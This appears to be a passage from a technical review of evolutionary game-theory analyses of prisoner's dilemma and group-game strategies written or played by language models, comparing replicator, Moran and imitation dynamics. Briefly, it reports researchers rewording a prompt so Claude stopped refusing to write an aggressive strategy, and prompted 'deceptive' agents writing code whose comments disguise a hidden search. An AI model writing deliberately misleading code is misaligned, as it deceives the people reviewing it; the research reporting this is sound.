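To rank the pairs, the researchers used α-Rank, which gives each player its own population of $m$ agents that all use one style. Occasionally a single agent switches to another style. If the new style earns $\Delta$ more than the old one, it takes over that population with probability

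$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-\alpha m\Delta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. A pair's score is the fraction of time that the process spends there in the long run. Unlike the replicator equation, this process includes chance, so a population can leave an equilibrium.

In the top pair, the first player preferred warm colours and small blocks, and the second preferred cool colours and large blocks. This pair scored 0.42 at $\alpha=2$ and close to 1 under stronger selection. In the only Nash equilibria, both players preferred small blocks and one also preferred warm colours. None of these equilibria were among the top six pairs.

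There are two reasons to be cautious about this ranking. First, the researchers report that no arrow leads out of the top pair, which would mean that neither player gains by switching. That should make the pair a Nash equilibrium, but they do not list it as one. Second, both players choose from the same styles, so if the game treats the players alike, the pair should get the same score with the players reversed, yet the reversed pair is missing from the top six.

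Small errors in the payoffs could explain the second problem. The first player's best and worst styles earned average payoffs of 3.18 and 3.13. With $m=100$ and $\alpha=2$, a style that earns 0.01 more than another is seven times as likely to replace it as to be replaced by it. With $\alpha=10$, it is about 20,000 times as likely.

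## Experiments with prisoner's dilemma strategies written by language models

In α-Rank, chance can carry a population away from an equilibrium. Chance matters even more in the main experiments with strategies written by language models, because each population has only 12 players. The payoff table in the running example comes from one of these experiments, so we can compare the replicator equation's predictions with what the simulated populations did.

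### From a prompt to a program

Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies in ordinary language. ChatGPT-4o then turned every description, including Claude's, into a Python function. The researchers preferred programs to having the models choose each move because earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent that copied them. Users can also inspect and test a program before relying on it.

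Besides the default and self-criticism prompts, the researchers used a "prose" prompt that disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. Both models still wrote strategies in the style of game theory. In an early version of this prompt about academics who could hide their findings from a colleague, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy. It stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

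They also repeated the matches with noise, which gave each move a 10 percent chance of switching to the opposite one.

### The Moran process

The Moran process is a model of selection in a population of fixed size. Willis and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Each of the 12 players plays a 1,000-round match against each of the other 11. For every match, a player draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random. Its total payoff is its fitness.
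2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness.
3. It picks one player to remove, with the same probability for everyone, and puts the copy in its place.
4. It repeats these steps until all 12 players have the same attitude.

An attitude that disappears cannot return, so every run ends in a uniform population. Fitness affects who gets copied but not who gets removed. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that the process has no step in which a player decides whether to adopt a strategy. The process therefore suits a market where newcomers copy successful agents and others leave for reasons unrelated to success. It is a poorer model of users who compare results and decide whether to switch.

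If all attitudes were equally fit, each would take over with a probability equal to its starting share. For aggression, that probability is 33 percent when the population starts with four players per attitude and 67 percent when it starts with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times for each setting.

| Runs that ended all-aggressive | Balanced start | Balanced, noise | Eight aggressive | Eight aggressive, noise |
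|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-criticism | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

Without noise, aggression did worse than its starting share in every setting except the running example with eight aggressive players, where the result was almost exactly the starting share.

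### Why the running example ended in aggression

In the running example, the replicator equation predicts that aggression shrinks whenever its share is below 74 percent. A population that starts with eight aggressive players out of 12, or 67 percent, should therefore end up cooperating, but 66 of 100 runs ended with every player aggressive.

Part of the difference comes from a detail that disappears in a large population. Under the replicator equation, a cooperative agent meets cooperative agents as often as their share of the whole population implies. In a group of 12, however, players do not meet themselves, so each of the two cooperative players has only one cooperative partner. The payoffs at the start are

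$$\text{aggressive: }\frac{7(1.81)+2(2.09)+2(2.26)}{11}=1.943$$

$$\text{cooperative: }\frac{8(1.55)+1(3.00)+2(2.99)}{11}=1.944$$

$$\text{neutral: }\frac{8(1.55)+2(2.99)+1(2.99)}{11}=1.943$$

In an infinite population with the same shares of each type, a cooperative agent would earn 2.03 points per round and an aggressive one 1.93. Leaving out the match against oneself removes this whole advantage, because a cooperative agent loses a partner against which it would earn 3.00 points per round, while an aggressive agent loses one against which it would earn only 1.81.

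In the first step, the number of aggressive players therefore has a 22 percent chance of rising by one and the same chance of falling by one, and otherwise stays the same. Willis and colleagues also conclude that aggression has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage at this mix.

The payoffs stop being equal as soon as the mix changes, so the full calculation has to cover every later step. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give an exact formula for two types. Starting with $i$ aggressive players out of $N$, the probability that aggression takes over is

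$$\phi_i=\frac{P_0+P_1+\dots+P_{i-1}}{P_0+P_1+\dots+P_{N-1}},\qquad P_0=1,\quad P_k=\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_k$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the fitness of a non-aggressive player divided by that of an aggressive player when there are $j$ aggressive players. If both types are always equally fit, every $\gamma_j$ is 1 and the formula gives the starting share, $i/N$.

Cooperative and neutral players earn almost the same in the running example, so they can count as one type. The formula then gives aggression a 61 percent chance from eight players and a 21 percent chance from four. The simulations gave 66 and 14 percent. With 100 runs, both differences from the formula are small enough to be due to chance.

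From the same starting shares of two thirds aggressive and one third non-aggressive, the formula gives aggression a chance of about 27 percent with 120 players and about 1 percent with 1,200. Traulsen and Hauert show that the process approaches a replicator-type equation as the population grows.

Adding the same amount to every payoff also weakens selection in this small-population Moran process, because it makes the players' fitnesses proportionally closer. The same change has no effect in the replicator equation. If every payoff in the running example were 10 points higher, aggression's chance of taking over from a balanced start would rise from 21 to 31 percent, close to its starting share.

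### The one-third law

A rare strategy can still take over a small population when the replicator equation predicts that it will die out. In the running example, cooperation needs a share of 22.2 percent to spread against aggression, so the equation predicts that a single cooperator will disappear. In the Moran process, the cooperator might by chance reproduce several times in a row and pass the threshold.

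Under the one-third law, a single newcomer is more likely to take over a population of $N$ players than a player with no advantage or disadvantage, whose chance is $1/N$, if its strategy's threshold is below one third. The threshold is the share of the population above which the strategy earns more than its rival. The law applies to two strategies that are each the best reply to themselves, in a large population under weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on fitness. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) credits the law to a 2004 paper by Nowak and colleagues.

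Traulsen and Hauert explain the one-third figure by the partners that the newcomer and its copies meet. Over the course of an invasion, about a third of these partners have the newcomer's strategy and two thirds have the old one, so the newcomer's strategy has to earn more than the old one in a population with that mix. In the running example, cooperation earns 2.03 and aggression 1.90 when a third of the players cooperate.

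*Universality of weak selection* (2010) lists several other processes for which researchers have derived the same law, including one that replaces the whole population in each generation. But *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes that the law requires selection to become weak first and the population to become large afterwards. If a population is large and selection is not correspondingly weak, rare strategies with a disadvantage almost never take over, as the replicator equation predicts.

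The running example shows both outcomes when its payoffs serve directly as fitness:

| Population | One cooperator takes over | With no advantage or disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 players | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| 120 players | 0.4% | 0.8% |

With 12 players, the cooperator's chance of taking over is slightly better than neutral, although it still fails more than 90 percent of the time. A single aggressor among 11 cooperators has a 2.8 percent chance. If new players of either type arrived rarely and equally often, a population of 12 would therefore spend about three quarters of its time cooperating.

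### Four newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs for each setting. Each provider's own model turned its strategies into code.

| Runs that ended all-aggressive | Balanced start | Balanced, noise | Eight aggressive | Eight aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prose | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
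| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-criticism | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-criticism | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prose | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, self-criticism | 27% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
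| GPT-5.4 Mini, prose | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, self-criticism | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

Two of the payoff tables lead to very different replicator flows.

| Payoff per round | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default: aggressive | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default: cooperative | 1.89 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
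| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose: aggressive | 1.29 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose: cooperative | 0.99 | 2.57 | 2.09 |

With Claude's default prompt, cooperation earns about 0.9 to 1.1 points more than aggression against every type of opponent. Under the replicator equation, aggression therefore disappears from any mix that includes cooperation.

With Gemini's prose prompt, aggressive strategies earn 0.31 more than cooperative ones against an aggressive opponent, but 0.78 less against a cooperative one. If only these two attitudes are present, cooperation therefore spreads when its initial share is above 28 percent and dies out when it is below.

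### Testing the payoff tables against the runs

Six cases provide a broader test of the replicator equation. Two use ChatGPT-4o's default prompt, one with noise and one without, and two are the Claude and Gemini cases above. The last two come from *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up study of Chinese models.

The next table compares the simulated runs with Traulsen and Hauert's formula, which needs only the payoffs. The calculation treats cooperative and neutral players as one type. The published tables for the newer models omit neutral players' payoffs, so the calculation assigns neutral players the same payoffs as cooperative players.

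| Model and prompt | Share above which aggression spreads, replicator equation | All-aggressive from four players: formula, runs | All-aggressive from eight players: formula, runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 76% | 21%, 14% | 61%, 66% |
| ChatGPT-4o, default, noise | never spreads | 20%, 16% | 52%, 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | never spreads | 2%, 2% | 13%, 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 68% | 24%, 24% | 66%, 65% |
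| Qwen3-Max, default | over 99.9% | 1%, 1% | 20%, 19% |
| GLM-5.1, prose | 71% | 22%, 21% | 65%, 70% |

The replicator equation predicts that aggression dies out in all 12 comparisons, since even eight aggressive players out of 12 are below every threshold. In the runs, all the players ended up aggressive between 1 and 70 percent of the time. The formula comes within seven percentage points of every result, and usually much closer, so the payoff tables were accurate enough to predict what happened. The replicator equation was wrong because it assumes an infinite population and was applied to 12 players.

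In the replicator equation, a strategy that always earns slightly more will take over as surely as one that always earns twice as much, only more slowly. In a small population, a strategy's odds of taking over depend on the size of its advantage. When eight players start out aggressive, aggression wins far more often against ChatGPT-4o's noisy cooperators than against Claude's, although cooperation earns more against every type of opponent in both cases.

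García and Traulsen make the related point that researchers can safely ignore strategies that always earn less than an alternative when using the replicator equation, but that these strategies can strongly affect the results in a finite population under weak selection.

### What noise does

Noise made aggressive outcomes more common from a balanced start in all 12 of the newer combinations. Willis and colleagues had seen the same tendency. They suggest that with noise, a player can't tell whether a defection was deliberate, so it has less reason to retaliate.

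Noise seems mostly to weaken selection, and aggression gains because selection had been working against it. Without noise, the newer models' runs ended all-aggressive on average 13 percent of the time from a balanced start and 42 percent from a start with eight aggressive players. With noise, the averages were 29 and 65 percent, close to the 33 and 67 percent that would result if attitude made no difference.

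The payoffs from the older models support this. With ChatGPT-4o's default prompt, noise reduces cooperation's advantage against a cooperative opponent from 0.91 to 0.45. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's self-criticism prompt, aggressive players in noisy games earn only 0.03 less than cooperative ones against every type of opponent. The replicator equation predicts that aggression will die out in this second case, but 37 percent of runs from a balanced start ended with only aggressive players.

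Gemini 2.5 Flash's prose prompt may be an exception. With noise, aggression took over in 40 percent of runs from the balanced start and 77 percent from the aggressive start, well above its starting shares, so aggression probably had a real advantage. In Zúñiga Bolívar's table, three of the 12 combinations exceeded 67 percent from the aggressive start, but Zúñiga Bolívar counts only two in the text, missing the 70 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

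### What the labels hide

The harm done by an all-aggressive population depends on the model and prompt, and can be small. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's self-criticism prompt, "aggressive" strategies earn 2.43 points per round against each other, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Of the runs that started with eight aggressive players, 59 percent ended with an all-aggressive population. With Qwen3-Max's default prompt, aggressive strategies never cooperate and earn 1.00 against each other, a third of what they would earn from mutual cooperation. However, only 19 percent of runs from the same start ended with an all-aggressive population.

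Strategies labelled aggressive tend to take over more often when they cooperate more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's default strategies cooperate with each other in 41 percent of rounds. They took over in 14 percent of balanced runs, compared with 2 percent for each of the other three models. The number of aggressive outcomes is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the payoffs are reported with it.

The difference between cooperative and neutral outcomes is even less informative. Zúñiga Bolívar reports a cooperative bias because cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 balanced settings without noise. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6's default prompt, cooperative and neutral outcomes each made up 49 percent, and the two shares were close in several other cases.

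*Not a Monolith* tested how much such counts depend on which model codes the strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini coded all the strategies from DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. DeepSeek V4 then recoded eight of the 75 strategies in each set. This changed the most common outcome in five of 12 settings, each time from cooperative to neutral or the reverse, and raised the number of cooperative wins from six to nine.

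The aggressive outcomes were more stable. With the default prompt and a balanced start, they ranged from 1 percent for Qwen3-Max to 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and recoding changed no model's figure by more than four percentage points. Zúñiga Bolívar's conclusion that these outcomes do not depend on who writes the code is too strong, because the test left about nine tenths of the programs unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Pro's figure also rose from 9 to 13 percent, which is a large increase relative to its starting value.

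The significance tests in both studies treat the 500 runs as the sample, so they compare particular sets of 75 programs, not all the programs the models might write. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this limit in the May study.

### Programs that read each other

In the experiments described so far, a program learns about its opponent only by playing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied open-source games, in which each program can also read the other's code before choosing a move. This makes new kinds of agreement possible, such as cooperating only with programs whose code shows that they will cooperate in return.

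They used one model, Kimi K2, with prompts for three types of agent: cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximizing. Two agents wrote programs that played each other, then rewrote them after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. The agents did this ten times per run, and each pairing had ten runs. Each row of the payoff table therefore represents a way of writing and revising programs, much as the rows in the experiments with trained agents represent learning methods.

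The agents played the prisoner's dilemma in matches of ten rounds. They also played the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Cooperation means collecting only coins of one's own colour.

The replicator flows had different attractors in the two games:

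- In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every mix shown, and both other types disappeared.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, the all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting mix decides between them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation does better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the Coin Game because a reciprocal strategy such as tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program. Protecting one's coins on a grid takes more complicated code. Over the ten rewrites, the programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma but more complex in the Coin Game.

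The deceptive population was stable, but this does not show that deception works, because such a population can be stable even if the other types earn only a little less against it. Deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents in either game, although they were the only type that often wrote code meant to mislead. One of them described a hidden look-ahead search and said the comments should present it as a slightly improved simple rule.

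The payoffs have error bars from the ten runs, but the flows have none. Resampling the runs would show how often each corner remains stable. Even a perfectly measured flow would describe only a very large population, and the experiments with 12 players show that a small group can behave differently.

### Models that choose every move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models choose each move themselves. Before each move, the model received the payoffs, the history of the current match and the probability that the match would end after each round. It wrote a short explanation and then chose to cooperate or defect.

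They ran seven tournaments. In the main ones, the population had 24 agents, with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After every agent had played all the others, the number of copies of each strategy changed according to

$$N_i^{\text{new}}=N_i\left(\frac{F_i}{\bar F}\right)^2$$

where $F_i$ is the strategy's average score per move and $\bar F$ is the average of these scores over the strategies still present. Payne and Alloui-Cros rounded the results to whole agents and adjusted the total back to 24. Each tournament had five such phases. The rule favours better earners, as the replicator equation does, but the square makes selection stronger, and it has none of the random copying and removal of the Moran process.

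The following results are for the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both small and now out of date.

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Cooperation by Gemini | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini | Copies of Gemini in the last phase | Copies of GPT-4o mini in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

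If a match against grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, ends with probability $p$ after each round, constant cooperation earns an expected total of $3/p$. Constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of $5+(1-p)/p$. A payoff maximizer should therefore cooperate only if $p$ is at most one half. Gemini's near-total switch to defection when the ending probability was 75 percent fits this calculation, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out.

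The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence because each of these tournaments ran only once. Rounding also hides differences in score. A strategy with two copies must score about 12 percent above average to gain a third copy, and about 13 percent below to lose one. In the 25 percent tournament, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium "sweet spot", but score differences of up to 10 percent could have persisted throughout without changing the population.

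### Fixed programs and agents that decide as they play

The agents in these tournaments had no memory from one match to the next, so each followed a fixed, partly random policy for a given prompt and ending probability, even though it chose its moves one at a time. Such a policy can have a row in a payoff table, just as a program can, but its payoffs are noisier and take more computation to measure because every move requires a new response from the model.

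A fixed policy can also look as if it were adapting to the population. In a tournament with three language models, Gemini's cooperation rose to 93 percent, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that it had recognised more intelligent opponents. But after mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated 99 percent of the time in both this tournament and the earlier 10 percent tournament. After a partner exploited it, it cooperated 9 percent of the time in this tournament and 3 percent in the earlier one. Most of the increase could therefore come from meeting partners that defected less. GPT-4o mini's responses changed more. Its cooperation after being exploited rose from 16 to 47 percent, which may reflect the different histories it saw.

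When strategies are programs written in advance, researchers can replay any pairing thousands of times, add noise to the same strategies, and read the code to find out why one lost. The comparison with the Moran runs shows that the resulting table can predict a population accurately as long as new players copy those same strategies.

A payoff table of fixed programs gives little information about how a model would respond to a change in the game. Gemini cooperated in 85 percent of its moves when matches were long and in 2 percent when they were short. A table measured in long matches would have placed it among the cooperators and failed completely to predict its play in short ones. Programs written for matches of 1,000 rounds also don't show how a model would respond to such changes, and neither do programs facing an agent that remembers earlier matches.

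The same model may also behave differently when it writes a program than when it chooses each move itself. Zúñiga Bolívar cites the move-by-move tournaments as independent support for the finding that Google's models are more aggressive than OpenAI's. But the tournaments measure how often Gemini defects when told to maximize its score, while the Moran runs measure how well its programs do when a prompt asks for aggression. With the default prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive programs took over only 2 percent of balanced runs, the same as GPT-5.4 Mini's. A direct test would have one model both write a program and choose moves, with the same instructions and the same game, and compare how often the program and the model cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round.

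## Experiments with imitation among users of language-model agents

In the two-player experiments, the simulation copied agents directly. In practice, people choose which model to run and what to tell it, and may change both after seeing someone else's agent do better. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of imitation among 512 users.

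Each user has a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, all small models) and an attitude, either selfish or collective. For every game, each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude and turned them into code. A user who copies a peer takes over the peer's model and attitude, then draws a new program written for that combination. The users play three group games of 20 rounds:

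- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 or contributes it. Contributions double, and the whole group shares the result equally.
- In the collective-risk game, each player also keeps 1 or contributes it. Everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator, and if everyone defects at once, nothing is left to regrow.

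Players see how many others cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so they cannot punish a particular defector.

### The Fermi rule and mutation

In each generation, every user plays four matches in random groups. The groups have 4 players in one set of runs and 64 in another. Each user then looks at one random peer and copies that peer with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{peer}}-\pi_{\text{own}})}}$$

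This is the Fermi rule. The payoffs $\pi$ are scaled from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest totals one player could earn, and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. At $\beta=1$, the main setting, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, a peer who earned 0.1 more 52 percent of the time, and a peer who earned 1 more, the largest possible difference, 73 percent of the time. Users therefore often copy someone who earned less than they did.

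On average, though, the population still moves the way the replicator equation predicts. If $x$ is the share of collective users, and $u_C$ and $u_S$ are the average payoffs of collective and selfish users, the expected change per generation is

$$\Delta x = x(1-x)\tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta(u_C-u_S)}{2}\right)$$

When the quantity inside the hyperbolic tangent is small, the function is almost equal to it, so at $\beta=1$ this is close to the replicator equation running at half speed.

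After copying, a user's model and attitude each have a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random. This mutation changes the attitude of about one user per generation. Unlike in the Moran process, no attitude disappears for good, so Willis and colleagues report average shares over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. If payoffs had no effect, mutation would keep the collective share at 50 percent on average.

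### Small groups and large groups

Collective users did much worse in large groups. Welfare in the table is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0 percent (the lowest possible total) to 100 percent (the highest).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
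| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, welfare equals the fraction of moves that are contributions, so players in large groups contributed only 4 percent of the time. Players in small groups contributed 65 percent of the time although only 40 percent of users were collective, which means many selfish strategies contributed too.

The 23 percent welfare in the collective-risk game is no better than universal defection, which gives 24 percent in a group of 64. Total welfare is lowest when a group misses the threshold by one contributor, because the contributions are then wasted.

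The dilemma is also harsher in larger groups. In a group of *n*, a contribution to the public good costs 1 and returns 2/*n* to the contributor, so the net cost is 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64. On the payoff scale that users compare, these net costs are 0.25 and 0.33.

In the other two games, larger groups also weaken the incentive to cooperate. In the collective-risk game, if each of the other players contributes half the time, one more contribution has a 0.375 probability of deciding whether a group of 4 reaches its threshold, and about a 0.10 probability in a group of 64. A contribution of 1 therefore returns 0.75 on average in the smaller group and 0.20 in the larger. In the common-pool game, defecting once at full stock gains a player 2 immediately. If everyone cooperates afterwards, the smaller stock reduces that player's payoff over the following rounds by about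 0.70 in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having many partners from the effect of weaker incentives. In the public goods game, raising the multiplication factor from 2 to 32 in groups of 64 would separate them by keeping the net cost of contributing at 0.5.

Once defection is common, selection against collective users is quite weak. At a steady share, the users lost through copying balance those gained through mutation:

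$$x(1-x)\,\frac{u_S-u_C}{2}\approx 0.0025\,(1-2x)$$

For the 11 percent in large public goods groups, this gives a payoff gap of about 0.04, far below the 0.33 gap between constant contributors and constant defectors. The gap is small because most collective strategies stop contributing when few others contribute. The estimate is rough because it ignores differences between the three models.

### Testing the group-selection explanation

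Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection protects collective users in groups of 4. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. When 40 percent of users are collective, a collective user's three partners are all collective 6.4 percent of the time. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are collective is about 1 in 10²⁵.

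They tested how much lucky groupings matter by raising the number of matches per generation from 4 to 16, which evens out each user's luck. The collective shares in small groups barely changed, at 40, 19 and 54 percent. But this is a weak test. At $\beta=1$ the copying rule responds almost in proportion to the payoff gap, so good and bad luck mostly cancel even with 4 matches. If collective users gain from meeting each other, averaging over more matches also wouldn't remove that advantage, because it is part of their expected payoffs.

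Changing the strength of selection is more informative.

| Collective users in groups of 4 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 53% | 40% | 18% |
| Collective risk | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Common pool | 61% | 56% | 12% |

Under stronger selection, the collective attitude's share falls to between 12 and 24 percent in all three games. If selection favoured this attitude overall, its share should rise further above 50 percent. The shares of 40 and 56 percent in the main experiment are therefore better read as signs of weak selection than as evidence that selection favours the collective attitude.

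The fall in the common-pool game does not reduce welfare. At $\beta=4$, 87 percent of users have selfish Gemini agents, but welfare rises to 94 percent because Gemini's selfish strategies harvest little enough in small groups to preserve the stock. With the other two models, the collective attitude has an advantage in this game. At $\beta=0.25$, collective users outnumber selfish ones by 16 to 5 percent for Claude and 17 to 7 percent for GPT.

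Reciprocity could explain this advantage without group selection. In the public goods game, the typical collective strategy from Claude or GPT is close to a rule that cooperates if at least one of three opponents did so in the previous round. One player can keep such partners cooperating in a group of 4 but has almost no influence in a group of 64. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could give every group the same proportion of collective users. Group selection would then have no differences between groups to act on, but reciprocity would still work.

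Selection between groups can be much stronger when whole groups compete. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

### New agents that learn from the survivors

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), found that the result of selection depends on the model. It used the donor game, in which a donor gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Twelve agents played 12 rounds, alternating between the two roles. No agent met the same partner twice, so agents could reward generosity only through reputation. A donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and what up to two earlier donors in the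 chain had given.

After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own. In five runs of ten generations per model, average resources rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly with GPT-4o and changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cooperation grew in the three Claude runs where first-generation donations averaged 50, 53 and 54 percent, but not in the two where they averaged 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest a threshold for initial donations, although five runs are too few to locate one.

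Adding an option to punish, in which a donor spends some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's, helped Claude agents and hurt Gemini agents. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06 percent.

Selection may not be the only cause of these changes. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. A model that tends to shift generosity in one direction would change the population even if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not test for this.

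*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control, in which agents were removed and copied at random. In the main experiment, 20 agents, all Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 percent in a market that charged for each unit of text the agents wrote. In the control, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. That rise was not statistically significant in ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone may account for about half of the gain in the first market.

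In the market that charged for text, shorter answers were cheaper, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes, even though the market did not reward wrong answers. Similarly, users who copy agents for their low cost or high earnings could spread a less cooperative way of playing without intending to.

### Choosing a model under different rules

In CoopEval, users choose only the model and not its attitude, because every prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points. Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of the discrete replicator equation on the payoff tables, starting from equal shares of six models. They did this for the four social dilemmas, both with and without added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile. One rule lets players hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan everyone knows in advance. Another lets them sign contracts that attach payments to particular actions.

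In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff, equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | not run |
| Reputation, longer chain of histories | 0.23 | not run |

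They did not run selection for reputation because partners change every round, so they could not sensibly build a table of fixed match-ups.

Without added rules, almost all the models defect. The exception is GPT-4o, which cooperates about half the time in most of the games. As users switch to models that earn more, GPT-4o disappears, and the others then earn less because they have nobody to exploit. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the same imitation removes the models that cooperate badly, and the remaining ones earn nearly the full cooperative payoff. Imitation can therefore increase cooperation or eliminate it, depending on which behaviour earns more.

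The high figures are for paths from a single starting point. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all of these rules, so a population that starts close to it might stay there. Each entry is also based on only three repetitions per match-up, and groups have at most three players.

### Higher stakes

Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves the path of the replicator equation unchanged, but in a finite population that follows the Fermi rule, it changes how reliably users copy higher earners. With $\beta=0.1$, a user has about a 60 percent chance of copying a peer who earned 4 more. If all payoffs are 100 times smaller, the chance falls to 50.1 percent, and if they are 1,000 times larger, the user practically always copies.

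Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, calculated how the size of payoffs affects a population of 100 agents choosing among "always cooperate", "always defect", tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. As payoffs grow, "always defect" takes over almost completely. Its share was higher at the largest payoffs than at the smallest in all 80 parameter settings tested.

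Five language models then played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemma matches, with the payoffs multiplied by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Taken together, the models' play resembled "always defect" less often as the stakes rose, which is the opposite of the population prediction. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 account for most of this change. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent across the ten payoff scales, and it mostly defected at the smallest payoffs. Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as payoffs rose.

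This gap does not refute the population model, because no one copied anyone else in these matches. The calculation keeps four strategies fixed and changes their shares, whereas the experiment gives the same models new stakes and records how their play changes. Han and colleagues therefore call the gap descriptive. A researcher would have to measure a new payoff table for the new stakes, just as for a new match length.

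The instructions that users copy may also have different effects depending on the payoffs and the model. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after being told "You are selfish" than after being told "You are cooperative". With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after being told "You are cooperative", but Qwen and Grok did not.

### Do the agents adapt?

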